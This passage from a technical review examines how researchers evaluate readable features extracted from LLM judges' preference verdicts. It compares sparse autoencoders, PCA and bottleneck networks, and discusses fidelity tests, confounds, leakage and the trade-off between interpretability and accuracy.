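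Detection scoring includes texts where the feature is inactive. Researchers use it for SAEs trained on a language model's internal activations, where each feature is active or inactive on a single passage. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of it to over 200 SAEs. A grader receives a feature's description and 14 passages. Ten are random, two activate the feature most strongly, and two are sampled with a preference for stronger activations. The grader predicts which passages activate the feature, and its accuracy is the score.

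The score needs a baseline, because a grader that always answered "inactive" would be right on 10 of the 14 passages, or 71%, if none of the random passages activated the feature. Karvonen and colleagues found that larger SAEs generally scored higher. They also note that such scores have not distinguished well between SAE designs, and may not capture insights researchers gain from examining features by hand.

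A more direct measure is sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 activating passages for each feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. Including the feature's description in the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general, so they left it out.

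In a test on an SAE with about a million features, most features did well, but some with high interpretability scores had low sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those activated on a fifth or fewer.

Most of the failures seem to come from the features rather than from poor imitations by the model. Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 of the passages that failed to activate a feature with the feature's original examples, without telling them which passages were generated. The raters called 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that did activate the feature.

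One cause is feature absorption. SAEs are trained to use few features at a time, so a general "mathematics" feature may stay off when a more specific "algebra" feature is on. Someone reading only the examples that activate the "mathematics" feature would not notice the ones it misses. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, so absorption may be rarer with 32 features. However, their smallest SAEs had about 4,000 features, so this is a long extrapolation.

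The method could carry over to preference features. A model would write new pairs of responses that differ in the same way as a feature's strongest examples. Researchers would then embed the pairs and check whether the feature activates with the right sign. An option that takes less work is to add pairs with zero activation to the existing test and see how often the grader answers "Neither".

### Counting the same idea twice

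Two features can both count as readable even if a reader learns little more from both than from one. In the ordinary SAEs that learned each concept twice, for example, both copies could have had accurate descriptions and been counted separately.

Redundancy is harder to spot when the descriptions are merely similar. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva has one feature for narrative prose instead of an itemised list and another for unstructured prose without an outline or formal letter template. Wedgwood has one feature for fulfilling potentially sensitive requests and another for fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests, both rather than refusing. In each case, the two features could draw a useful distinction or be nearly the same. Telling which would require looking beyond the wording and also checking how often the features are active on the same pairs and whether their activations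 agree.

When choosing the size of their SAE, Movva and colleagues measured how similar the features were in meaning and counted how many had significant descriptions. They looked for settings with low redundancy and a high count, which guards against enlarging the SAE just to raise the count.

Movva and colleagues also used regression to test whether the features overlap in what they predict. If two features carry the same information about people's choices, neither adds much once the other is in the regression, so they are less likely to be statistically significant. They ran a regression for each of five datasets, using the ten features with the largest effects in that dataset. Of the 50 features, 43 were significant, compared with 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model proposes principles that might explain people's choices. This test doesn't separate redundancy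 from predictiveness, because a clear and distinct feature will also fail if people don't care about it.

### Asking people

Movva and colleagues asked three machine learning researchers from outside the project to rate 47 features from five datasets. A feature counted as interpretable if its meaning was clear and the rater could easily decide whether a response had the feature. It counted as helpful if it helped the rater understand what people prefer and seemed worth exploring further. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful.

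The 47 out of 47 result is weak evidence of how many features in a typical set are readable, because Movva and colleagues had already removed features whose descriptions failed the fidelity test, then picked those with the largest effects on people's choices. The raters also judged the wording of the concepts without checking it against activations, so they could find "Uses numbered lists" clear even if the feature tracked length. Fidelity tests and human ratings therefore detect different failures, and a feature needs to do well on both.

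The helpfulness ratings can identify descriptions that are accurate and clear but too obvious or too vague to be useful, which fidelity scores can't do. The raters judged six of the 47 features to have such descriptions. Because these ratings are only opinions, a stronger study would give the descriptions to some people and not others, then compare how well the two groups did on a task, such as finding flaws in a judge or predicting its verdicts.

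Another check compares features with the reasons people gave for their preferences. Some annotators in Community Alignment had written down their reasons, which the SAE never used. For 5,000 pairs, Movva and colleagues had a language model decide whether any of the four active features matched the annotator's reason. About 60% of the reasons matched at least one, compared with about 33% for four random inactive features.

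The gap of 27 percentage points is good evidence that the active features are related to what people noticed. But the 60% match rate would be misleading on its own, because 33% matched by accident, perhaps because some features are broad or the model was lenient. A low match rate would also have been hard to interpret, since people often leave out reasons or don't know what influenced them.

### Objections to automated scores

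The automated test uses models to grade the work of other models. In Wedgwood's study, the describer, the grader and the embedding model all come from OpenAI, so a phrase like "frames situations in terms of resilience" might have a meaning shared by these models that people would not recognise.

The activations are fixed before anyone writes a description, so an empty phrase can't pass just because both models rate it as convincing. Random mistakes by the grader tend to lower the fidelity. Mistakes that correlate with the feature are a bigger problem. For example, if a feature mostly tracks length and the grader tends to call longer responses "more thoughtful", then "more thoughtful" could pass as a description of that feature.

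Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' judgements in detection scoring correlated with people's. This is reassuring, but detection scoring is a different task. People could check the measure directly by grading a sample of the same pairs, and the fidelity could then be calculated from their answers. Ten features with 100 pairs each would take 1,000 judgements, which is little work for a measure that comparisons of methods depend on.

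A more surprising objection is that SAEs can get similar scores when they are trained on networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models and of versions of the same models with random weights. Another model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in a passage activated that feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. The gap was wider in small models, where the random versions scored relatively low.

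Heap and colleagues included a control in which each word's embedding was replaced with fresh random noise every time the word appeared. Its scores were near chance, which shows that the test did not pass everything. They suggest that random networks scored well because they may preserve, or even strengthen, patterns already in the text. The features from random networks were also simpler and tended to activate on one or a few specific words, whereas the trained models' features became less tied to particular words in later layers. The interpretability score did not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues stress that trained models may still contain features that random ones lack.

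This objection is most serious for researchers who want to know what a network has learned to compute. Someone explaining a judge's verdicts wants to know how the responses differ, and a simple pattern already in the text, such as the use of lists, is a good answer. But the result still means that a high count of readable features is weak evidence that the method for finding them is good.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by randomising parts of the SAE itself. They used BatchTopK, the type of SAE that Movva and Wedgwood also use, and tested descriptions on 50 passages that activated a feature and 50 that did not. Descriptions of the fully trained SAE's features had an average accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for a version whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points.

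That comparison is less damning than it sounds, because this SAE could still learn a good deal. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature activates, at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

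Researchers could run the same check on preference features by replacing the trained encoder with 32 random directions, keeping only the strongest activations on each pair, and putting the results through the usual test. With Wedgwood's settings, this would take only 32 descriptions and 3,200 grader answers. The number of readable features would show how much of a trained SAE's count comes from sparsity and the structure of the embeddings.

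Finally, the number of features that pass depends on how many the researchers ask for. A set of 128 has more chances to produce passes than a set of 32, and the Bonferroni correction barely compensates. With 100 test pairs, it raises the required correlation from 0.31 for 32 features to only about 0.35 for 128. Reporting the share that pass instead favors small sets, because a method could score 100% by producing three obvious features.

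Wedgwood and colleagues deal with this by giving every method 32 features, which makes the counts comparable at that size, but the ranking could differ at other sizes. Extracting more features with PCA leaves the earlier ones unchanged, while a larger SAE has to be trained again and may divide up the differences in another way. Repeating the comparison with 8, 16, 32 and 64 features, and merging near-duplicates before counting, would show whether one method finds more readable differences at other sizes too or only at 32.

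## What happened when five methods were compared

Wedgwood and colleagues had five methods each produce 32 features from the same pairs of responses, then ran both tests on every set. The pairs came from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM. The researchers kept only the first exchange of each English conversation, and only one pair per prompt. They also used a language model to screen out prompts that call for an objectively correct answer, because a judge comparing two answers to a factual question should mostly go by which one is correct, and features of this kind are unlikely to capture correctness. The remaining 27,734 pairs are about advice, opinions and creative writing, so the results may not carry over to maths or code.

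The judges were gpt-5.1, claude-sonnet-4.5 and gemini-3-flash-preview, all of which now have successors. Each judge agreed with the human choice on 68% to 71% of pairs and with each of the other two judges on about 82%. When three judges split on an A-or-B verdict, exactly two of the three pairings of judges disagree, so these rates imply that all three gave the same verdict on about 73% of pairs. The three AUCs for a method are therefore based largely on the same verdicts and shouldn't count as three independent results.

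### The five methods

| Method | What it breaks into features | Role of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Embedding differences | None |
| SAE | Embedding differences | None |
| SAE with Lasso | Embedding differences | Select 32 of 128 features |
| Bottleneck with PCA | Last hidden layer of a network | Train the network |
| Bottleneck with SAE | Last hidden layer of a network | Train the network |

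PCA and the SAE are both designed to rebuild the embedding difference as accurately as possible from a few numbers. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), notes that PCA is the best solution when the encoder and decoder are both linear. An SAE can have more features than its input has numbers, but this one has only 32, of which about four are active on a pair, so it can't rebuild the differences better than PCA does with 32 directions and will usually do worse.

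The bottleneck methods start from a network that scores one response at a time. Its input combines the prompt embedding $p$ with the response embedding $r$:

$$\phi(p,r) = [\,p;\; r;\; p \odot r;\; |p-r|\,]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two embeddings number by number, and the last part is the absolute difference between them at each position. The resulting 6,144 numbers per response pass through hidden layers of 512 and 128 units, then the 32-unit bottleneck, from which the network computes the score. The network has about 3.2 million weights but only roughly 22,000 training pairs.

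PCA with 32 directions only rotates the bottleneck's 32 numbers, so it loses no information. The AUC for this method therefore measures how well the network predicts, and PCA affects only whether people can describe the features. An SAE on the same layer could lose information because it switches some features off.

### The results

| Method | Interpretable features (of 32) | AUC, GPT | AUC, Claude | AUC, Gemini |
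|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SAE | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SAE with Lasso | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Bottleneck with PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Bottleneck with SAE | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

PCA and the plain SAE each have a single count because they produce the same features for all three judges. The other methods produce a different set for each judge, so their counts are given as ranges.

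Among the methods that learn from the texts alone, using more readable features reduces accuracy very little. The SAE has 14 more readable features than PCA, and its AUC is 0.02 lower for gpt-5.1 and 0.01 lower for the other two judges. Sampling error could explain differences this small, although a slight loss would be expected because the SAE describes each pair with about four active features instead of 32.

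Movva and colleagues found almost the same difference in readability. On average across seven datasets of mostly human choices, 19.6 of their 32 SAE features had descriptions that passed, compared with 4.9 for PCA. They tested descriptions on random pairs with nonzero activations, so PCA's poor result doesn't depend on Wedgwood's use of strong activations. If anything, using strong activations should have helped PCA.

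Another method involved no learning and used the 32 embedding numbers that varied most as features. Of these, 12.7 passed on average. The SAE's lead over this cruder method is about seven features, compared with about fifteen over PCA, so PCA is a weak baseline. The average fidelity was 0.33 for the SAE, 0.20 for the raw embedding numbers and 0.13 for PCA. A description needed about 0.18 to pass, so many of the raw numbers probably passed narrowly.

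Lasso raises the SAE's AUC to match PCA's for every judge, but leaves 7 to 17 readable features. The best predictors may be harder to read, but some of the drop in readable features could come from using a larger SAE. In a separate test, Movva and colleagues found that the share of features that were both readable and distinct fell from 39.3% to 29.2% when the number of features rose from 32 to 128. If Wedgwood's count of readable features fell in the same proportion, 32 features picked at random from the larger SAE would include about 13 readable ones, near the middle of the observed range.

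Bottleneck methods, which learn features from the verdicts, have an AUC about 0.18 higher than PCA. For gpt-5.1, a classifier using PCA misorders 37 in 100 pairs of a B verdict and an A verdict, while one using the bottleneck misorders 19. But no set of bottleneck features had more than six readable ones, so these methods predict the verdicts well and provide few descriptions to explain them. The bottleneck with an SAE still has at least as many readable features as PCA, so PCA has no advantage over it.

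### Where the 138% comes from

Wedgwood and colleagues describe the supervised improvement as 138%. This compares gains over chance for gpt-5.1:

$$\frac{0.81-0.50}{0.63-0.50} - 1 = \frac{0.31}{0.13} - 1 \approx 1.38$$

The same calculation gives 113% for claude-sonnet-4.5 and 100% for gemini-3-flash-preview, so 138% is the highest of the three. The 138% figure is also sensitive to rounding because the denominator is small: AUCs that round to 0.81 and 0.63 could give about 126% to 152%. "Roughly double the gain over chance" is a safer summary for all three judges.

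The abstract calls the SAE-based approaches "competitive" at predicting the judges' decisions, which is fair in comparison with PCA. But the plain SAE's readable features capture less than half of the bottleneck's gain over chance: 35% for gpt-5.1, 44% for claude-sonnet-4.5 and 47% for gemini-3-flash-preview.

### Does the gap show nonlinearity?

Wedgwood and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence of nonlinearity, meaning that the judges' preferences depend on the embeddings in ways that no weighted sum can capture. The network has hidden layers that could capture such patterns. But it also had the verdicts during training and the prompt in its input, while PCA and the plain SAE had neither. Any of these three differences could have raised the AUC.

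Training on the verdicts can help even without nonlinearity. PCA keeps the directions along which responses vary most, but a judge's verdicts may depend on a direction along which responses vary little. Each PCA feature is a weighted sum of the 1,536 numbers in the embedding difference, and the final regression takes a weighted sum of those features, so the prediction is also a weighted sum of the 1,536 numbers. A logistic regression trained directly on all 1,536 might find much better weights. Its AUC would show how much PCA lost by keeping the wrong directions, but it isn't among the five methods.

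The prompt can also help without hidden layers. A judge that likes numbered lists in advice but not in condolences may seem to call for a nonlinear model, but the products in $\phi$ already allow for this. If a linear model scores each response from $\phi$, the difference between the scores is

$$s_A - s_B = \sum_k (v_k + w_k p_k)(e_{A,k} - e_{B,k}) + \sum_k t_k\big(|p_k - e_{A,k}| - |p_k - e_{B,k}|\big)$$

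where $v$, $w$ and $t$ are the weights on the response, the products and the gaps. The prompt on its own cancels, since both responses share it. But the weight on each embedding difference is now $v_k + w_k p_k$, which changes with the prompt. The second sum lets the model reward a response for staying close to the prompt, which might capture some of its relevance.

Models that predict human choices give a rough idea of how much each ingredient could matter. Movva and colleagues report AUCs for several such models on the three datasets that Wedgwood pooled. Averaged over the three, the SAE features reached 0.686. A linear classifier on the full embedding differences reached 0.699, and adding the prompt embedding raised this to 0.705. The reward model, a nonlinear network that reads the text itself, reached 0.736. Across all their datasets, a linear classifier had an AUC of 0.717 from the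 responses alone, and less than 0.01 more with products of prompt and response added.

The reward model improves on the linear classifier with the prompt by about 0.03, the largest of these steps. This gives Wedgwood's interpretation some support, although part of the 0.03 may come from details in the text that the embeddings leave out. The bigger problem is that the whole gap for human choices is only 0.05, less than a third of the gap for LLM judges, so we can't use the human data to determine what makes up the rest of the LLM judges' gap.

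LLM judges might simply be less noisy than people. If random errors flip a share $\varepsilon$ of verdicts and A and B win equally often, every method's gain over chance shrinks by the same factor:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{noisy}} - 0.5 = (1-2\varepsilon)(\mathrm{AUC} - 0.5)$$

Cleaner verdicts would therefore widen the gap between methods, but they would also raise the AUC of the SAE features. Those features average an AUC of 0.64 for the three LLM judges, lower than the 0.686 for human choices, so less noise can't explain both the gap and the lower AUC.

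Pooling the datasets might explain some of it. Movva and colleagues trained a separate SAE and fitted separate weights for each dataset, while Wedgwood's main analysis combines all three datasets. Movva found that people on LMArena often have opposite preferences to people in Community Alignment and PRISM. If an LLM judge's preferences also depend on the type of conversation, a single weight for each feature would average over those differences, whereas a network that receives the prompt can adjust for the type of conversation. Fitting the final regression separately on each dataset, with the same features, would test this.

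### Runs that would separate the causes

Four models trained on the same verdicts, with the same split, would cover every combination of prompt and hidden layers:

| Model trained on the verdicts | Has the prompt | Has hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the embedding differences | No | No |
| Logistic regression on $\phi$ | Yes | No |
| Network on the response embeddings | No | Yes |
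| Full bottleneck network | Yes | Yes |

If logistic regression on the embedding differences had an AUC of about 0.80, nonlinearity would explain almost nothing, and the problem would be that PCA and the SAE keep the wrong directions. If its AUC stayed near 0.68 and the network without the prompt reached 0.80, Wedgwood's interpretation would be right. The prompt might also help only when combined with hidden layers, in which case the full network would do much better than the effect of either alone would suggest.

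Wedgwood and colleagues mention a logistic regression on $\phi$ as a baseline for their network, so one of the four additional models already exists. Adding all four to the main comparison with the five methods would help. A further run could use an autoencoder with hidden layers, trained without the verdicts, to check whether nonlinear features predict better when they haven't been selected for prediction. None of these runs requires new verdicts from the judges or new embeddings.

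### How much could leakage explain?

Wedgwood and colleagues don't say whether the network and the final classifier shared a test split. With independent splits, the reported AUC would be roughly

$$0.8 \times \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{seen}} + 0.2 \times \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{new}}$$

The inflation is then four fifths of the difference between the network's AUC on its training pairs and its AUC on new pairs. A difference of 0.05 would inflate the result by 0.04, which is enough to matter, but most of the gap would remain.

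For leakage to explain the whole gap for gpt-5.1, the network's AUC would have to be about 0.86 on its training pairs and only 0.63 on new ones. A network with 3.2 million weights could overfit that badly, but Wedgwood's early-stopping rule makes it unlikely. A simple check would be to shuffle the verdicts, train the network on them, and run the rest of the procedure unchanged. Shuffled verdicts have no real pattern to learn, so an AUC clearly above 0.5 would reveal a leak.

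Peer review offers little reassurance on this point. Wedgwood presented the work in April 2026 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. According to its call for papers, the workshop welcomed unfinished work and did not expect reviewers to consider appendices, and the paper describes the splits only in its appendix.

### The count of readable features is also confounded

The counts for the bottleneck methods may be low partly because Wedgwood and colleagues tested the descriptions with a grader that doesn't see the prompt. That is reasonable for PCA and SAE features based on embedding differences, which don't use the prompt either, but a bottleneck feature can depend on it. For example, a feature might track whether a response answers the user's question. A person reading the whole exchange could easily check this, while the grader would have to guess the question from the responses.

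Adding the prompt to the grader's instructions would show how many bottleneck features fail because the grader doesn't see it. The two bottleneck methods have 192 features across the three judges, so testing each on 100 pairs would take 19,200 short answers from gpt-5-mini. The network without the prompt would be another check, because its features depend only on the responses. If those features were just as hard to describe, the missing prompt could not be the main reason for the low counts.

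## Why the most predictive features are hard to read

Features taken from the bottleneck network predict the judges' verdicts much better than SAE features do, but almost none of them have a description that passes. At least four mechanisms could make predictive features hard to describe. Part of this question can be answered with algebra, and a little more with measurements on other data, but nobody has tested how much each mechanism matters for LLM judges.

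### The same information on different axes

In the flatmate pair, "gives concrete rules" has an activation of 1.8 and a weight of 0.5, while sympathy has an activation of −0.9 and a weight of 0.3. Together they add 0.63 to the score for response A. Now replace the two features with their scaled sum and difference:

$$u = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.64, \qquad v = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2} \approx 1.91$$

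Weights of 0.57 on $u$ and 0.14 on $v$ give the same total of 0.63 and the same predictions for every other pair. But $u$ measures rules and sympathy together, and $v$ measures rules instead of sympathy, so a reader of the new features would conclude that the judge mainly likes responses that combine the two.

This works for any number of features. Let $R$ be a rotation, meaning a matrix with $R^\top R = I$ (it may also flip an axis, as in the example). If we rotate the features $z$ and the weights $\beta$ together, then

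$$(R\beta)\cdot(Rz) = \beta^\top R^\top R z = \beta\cdot z, \qquad \lVert R\beta\rVert^2 = \lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

So every set of weights for the old features has a counterpart for the new ones, with the same predictions and the same L2 penalty. The best weights for the two sets of features are therefore counterparts too, and they give the same fitted probabilities and the same AUC. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) gives a version of this proof. PCA also subtracts the mean from each feature, but changing the constant $\alpha$ makes up for that, as long as the penalty doesn't include $\alpha$.

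The result doesn't hold for Lasso, because rotation changes the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, that sum falls from 0.8 to 0.71, while the sum of squares stays at 0.34. Rescaling the features after the rotation would also break the equality.

PCA on the 32-unit bottleneck is only a rotation, so any other rotation of the layer would have the same AUC of 0.81 for gpt-5.1. Wedgwood and colleagues count the readable features for PCA's axes but not for the 32 original units, which might have had more or fewer. Similarly, PCA on the embedding differences has four readable features, but another choice of axes within the same 32 dimensions could have more with the same AUC. Making features more readable lowers accuracy only when a method drops features or sets some of their values to zero.

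PCA isn't designed to find axes that people can name. Suppose rules and sympathy have equal variance across a dataset and are even slightly correlated. PCA's two directions are then exactly their sum and difference, so it would replace two clear features with $u$ and $v$. People can still describe a blend of two properties, but a blend of 20 is harder to describe.

*Network Dissection* (2017) counted the distinct visual concepts that matched individual units in one layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, then applied random rotations of increasing size to that layer. The rotated versions could distinguish images exactly as well as the original, but a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that rotation significantly reduced the number of matched concepts in both networks tested. Earlier work had found individual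 units no more meaningful than random combinations of them. This result was evidence that training can make individual units more readable than such combinations.

A more recent comparison, *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026), uses text. It used the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether clinical trials would be completed. It fitted the same kind of sparse linear classifier, or probe, to an SAE's features, to the model's own neurons, and to as many random directions as the SAE has features. One language model named each feature the probe selected. A second model, given only the name, had to separate ten passages that activated the feature from ten that didn't. The name passed if the second model made at most about three mistakes. The table shows how many names passed and each probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on completed and terminated trials, where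 50 is chance).

| Features in the probe | Names that pass, strong activations | Names that pass, weak to strong activations | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 46% | 25% | 64.8 |
| Neurons | 25% | 7% | 56.9 |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% | 62.9 |

The SAE has more than twice as many readable features as the random directions and is at least as accurate, with a lead of 1.8 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.9). It also needed fewer features when Shen predicted the number of participants instead. With 107 SAE features, the average error was 363, and it took 408 random directions to do as well. The best 107 random directions had an error of 379.

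These results fit the rotation argument but don't test it, because the random directions aren't a rotation of the SAE's features, each set keeps only its largest activations, and the probe uses an L1 penalty like Lasso's. The fall from 46% to 25% is also relevant to Wedgwood's count, which uses only strong activations.

The choice of axes affects prediction in one situation, where verdicts are scarce and depend on a few nameable properties. Readable axes can then improve prediction. Ng proved that the number of training examples a rotation-invariant method needs can grow in proportion to the number of irrelevant features, even if a single feature determines the answer. With an L1 penalty, the number grows only logarithmically. As *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) explains, a rotation-invariant method can't favour any direction, so it puts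 weight on many irrelevant ones. In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 features, only one of them relevant, the error approached 50% with an L2 penalty but stayed very low with L1. With 32 features and about 22,000 training pairs, the effect is probably negligible.

### Small differences that add up

An SAE's sparsity makes each pair easier to describe, but a judge's verdict could depend on many small differences that the SAE has set to zero.

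Suppose two responses differ on 32 independent properties, each normally distributed, and the judge weights them all equally and chooses the response with the higher total. If a method keeps only the largest eighth of the values, or four per pair on average, it keeps about half of the total variance. The correlation $\rho$ between the kept sum and the full sum is then $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71. Treating both sums as normal gives

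$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac12 + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{\sqrt2} = \frac12 + \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\pi}{6} = \frac56$$

All 32 values would predict this judge perfectly, while the four largest predict it with an AUC of about 0.83. Leaving out any one of the other 28 matters little, since each is smaller than the four kept.

Real losses from sparsity seem to be much smaller. In Wedgwood's comparison, replacing PCA with an SAE lowers AUC by at most 0.02, whether on the embedding differences or on the bottleneck layer, which is far too little to explain a gap of 0.18.

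In Shen's experiments, accuracy drops more when features also lose their numerical values. His readable probe records only whether each concept is present in a trial's protocol, while a second probe uses how strongly and how often the named features are active. The second probe's balanced accuracy averages 73.4 over five tasks, compared with 68.7 for the readable probe. The difference ranges from about 2 points for trial duration to 10 for sample size. Some of it may arise because the second probe also uses twice as much of the text and a different penalty.

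Every feature in the more accurate probe has a name, but its predictions are still hard to explain because the five largest contributions make up only 2–3% of a prediction. In the readable probe for trial completion, the five largest account for an average of 38% of the weight of the concepts present. Counting readable features would not reveal this problem, because a person can understand every feature and still be unable to follow a sum of several hundred.

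### One score from 32 units

The bottleneck network has a different problem, which comes from how Wedgwood and colleagues train it. Its 32 units are linear combinations of the 128 hidden units $h$ before them, and the score is a linear combination of the 32:

$$c = Vh + d, \qquad s = w\cdot c + b = (V^\top w)\cdot h + \text{constant}$$

The second equation shows that the score depends on a single direction in the hidden layer. A network that computed the score directly from the 128 hidden units could make the same predictions. The bottleneck therefore doesn't force the network to summarise a response in 32 separate properties.

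Nor does training push the units apart. If $L$ is the training loss, the signal that reaches unit $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_k} = w_k\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}$$

On any one response, all 32 units receive the same correction, scaled by each unit's weight in the score. Rotating $c$ and $w$ together leaves every score unchanged, so the loss is the same whether one unit measures sympathy and another measures lists or both measure a mixture. Training AlexNet to distinguish many kinds of scene may have put more pressure on it to keep different visual concepts separate.

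In an extreme case, we could rotate the layer so that its first axis points along $w$. The first feature would be the network's score, up to scale, and the other 31 would add nothing to the network's prediction. That one feature would have the network's full AUC, but the best description of it might be "whatever this judge likes". A more specific description would cover only part of it, and a reader could easily see something different in each of five example pairs.

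These equations prove that the training objective doesn't favour readable units. This may explain why so few of Wedgwood's bottleneck features pass, but that is still a conjecture, since a network can end up with readable units by accident. One simple check would be to predict the verdicts from the score difference alone. If the AUC stayed near 0.81 for gpt-5.1, the 32 features would contain little predictive information beyond that difference. Another would be to describe the raw units and several random rotations of them, to see whether any have more readable features than PCA's axes.

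The concept bottleneck models that Wedgwood and colleagues cite as their precedent (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) avoid this problem through more supervision. People label the concepts in advance, and the model is trained to match each unit to its label. Without those labels, the bottleneck has the same structure, but its units have no assigned meanings.

### When a preference depends on the prompt

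Suppose a hypothetical judge compares a refusal with a helpful answer. It always chooses the refusal when the request is harmful and the answer when the request is harmless. Half of the requests are harmful, and the order of the responses is random.

Let $x$ be +1 if A refuses and −1 if B does, and let $h$ now be +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. There are four equally common cases:

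| Request | Refusing response | Winner | Score from $ax + bh$ | Product $xh$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A | A | $a+b$ | +1 |
| Harmful | B | B | $-a+b$ | −1 |
| Harmless | A | B | $a-b$ | −1 |
| Harmless | B | A | $-a-b$ | +1 |

Refusal alone has an AUC of 0.5, because A refuses in half the cases it wins and half the cases it loses. The product $xh$ separates the winners perfectly, so its AUC is 1.

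Adding harmfulness to a linear model doesn't help. With weights $a$ and $b$, the scores in the two cases where A wins are $a+b$ and its negative, and the scores where B wins are $a-b$ and its negative. Whichever pair is further from zero, one of its scores is above both scores in the other pair and one is below both, so the AUC is exactly 0.5 for every $a$ and $b$. The prompt can help only if it changes the weight the model gives to refusing.

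This explains why Movva and colleagues could find no consistent benefit from adding the prompt embedding to their linear classifier, even if people's preferences depended on the prompt.

A linear model can capture such a rule if it also receives products of the prompt and response embeddings, but it may need a great many of them. If harmfulness is a direction $m$ in the prompt embedding $p$ and refusal is a direction $n$ in the response difference $e_\Delta$, the model needs

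$$(m\cdot p)(n\cdot e_\Delta) = \sum_{k,l} m_k n_l\, p_k e_{\Delta,l}$$

That sum has 1,536², or about 2.4 million, products. Wedgwood's network receives only the 1,536 that pair numbers from the same position, but its hidden layers can approximate combinations of the others, which may explain part of its higher AUC.

The predictive feature in this example, "refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones", is clear to anyone who can see the request. But Wedgwood's grader isn't given the request. If it picked the refusal every time, its answers would have no correlation with the feature, and a good description would fail.

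Fully describing a real judge in this way could still take up to 320 separate preferences, one for each combination of ten types of request and 32 properties of responses. The length needed in practice depends on how many of these preferences differ enough from the average to be worth mentioning.

If a fifth of the requests in this example are harmful, a model that ignores the prompt and assumes that the judge always dislikes refusals gets an AUC of 0.8. In a dataset with few harmful requests, a feature can therefore have a high AUC and a simple description that is wrong for the harmful requests, where safety matters most.

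### Must readable features predict worse?

Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that simplicity and accuracy usually conflict. His main example compared a decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a short series of questions, with a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. He graded the tree A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and the forest F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He was generalising from experience with many datasets, which doesn't prove that a simple model must be worse. Breiman also thought researchers could learn more by studying an accurate complex model than by reading a simple one that described the data badly.

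Cynthia Rudin argued the opposite in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She called it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable, especially for structured data with meaningful variables. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and prior offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score.

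Her general argument starts from Breiman's own observation that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. He noted that there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and that many of the resulting regressions may have nearly the same error. Rudin reasons that a set of good models this large will often contain one that people can understand. She also objects to explaining a complex model after training it, because the explanation can't match the model everywhere without being equivalent to it. An SAE fitted to an already trained bottleneck is open to this objection.

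Text also has many good models, since rotation alone gives infinitely many feature sets with identical predictions, but any or all of them may not be readable. A short rule is easy to follow in Rudin's rearrest example because the variables already have names, but a short rule about the 417th number in an embedding is useless to a reader. For text, a simple model can be accurate only if researchers first find named features that contain the relevant information.

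How well readable features predict seems to depend on the data. Movva's SAE features come close to the reward model on LMArena, as Rudin would predict, but fall far short of it on HH-RLHF, where Movva and colleagues suggest that simple rules may not explain people's choices as well. Shen's results also support both views. When features are recorded only as present or absent, the readable SAE is at least as accurate as random directions, but the probe that uses full activations is more accurate and much harder to explain.

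*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs with more readable features are also more useful. It compared 90 SAEs trained on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. It measured utility by steering, which means amplifying a feature inside the model to push its output towards the matching concept. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance (Kendall's $\tau_b$) was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs.

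The association was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a correlation of 0.54 at about 50 active features. At about 520 active features, the correlation was −0.22, not statistically distinguishable from zero. When Wang and colleagues compared SAEs of matched sparsity, the average correlation was 0.17 (interval −0.03 to 0.36), so sparsity may explain much of the overall correlation. They also report that the relationship disappeared when they selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word.

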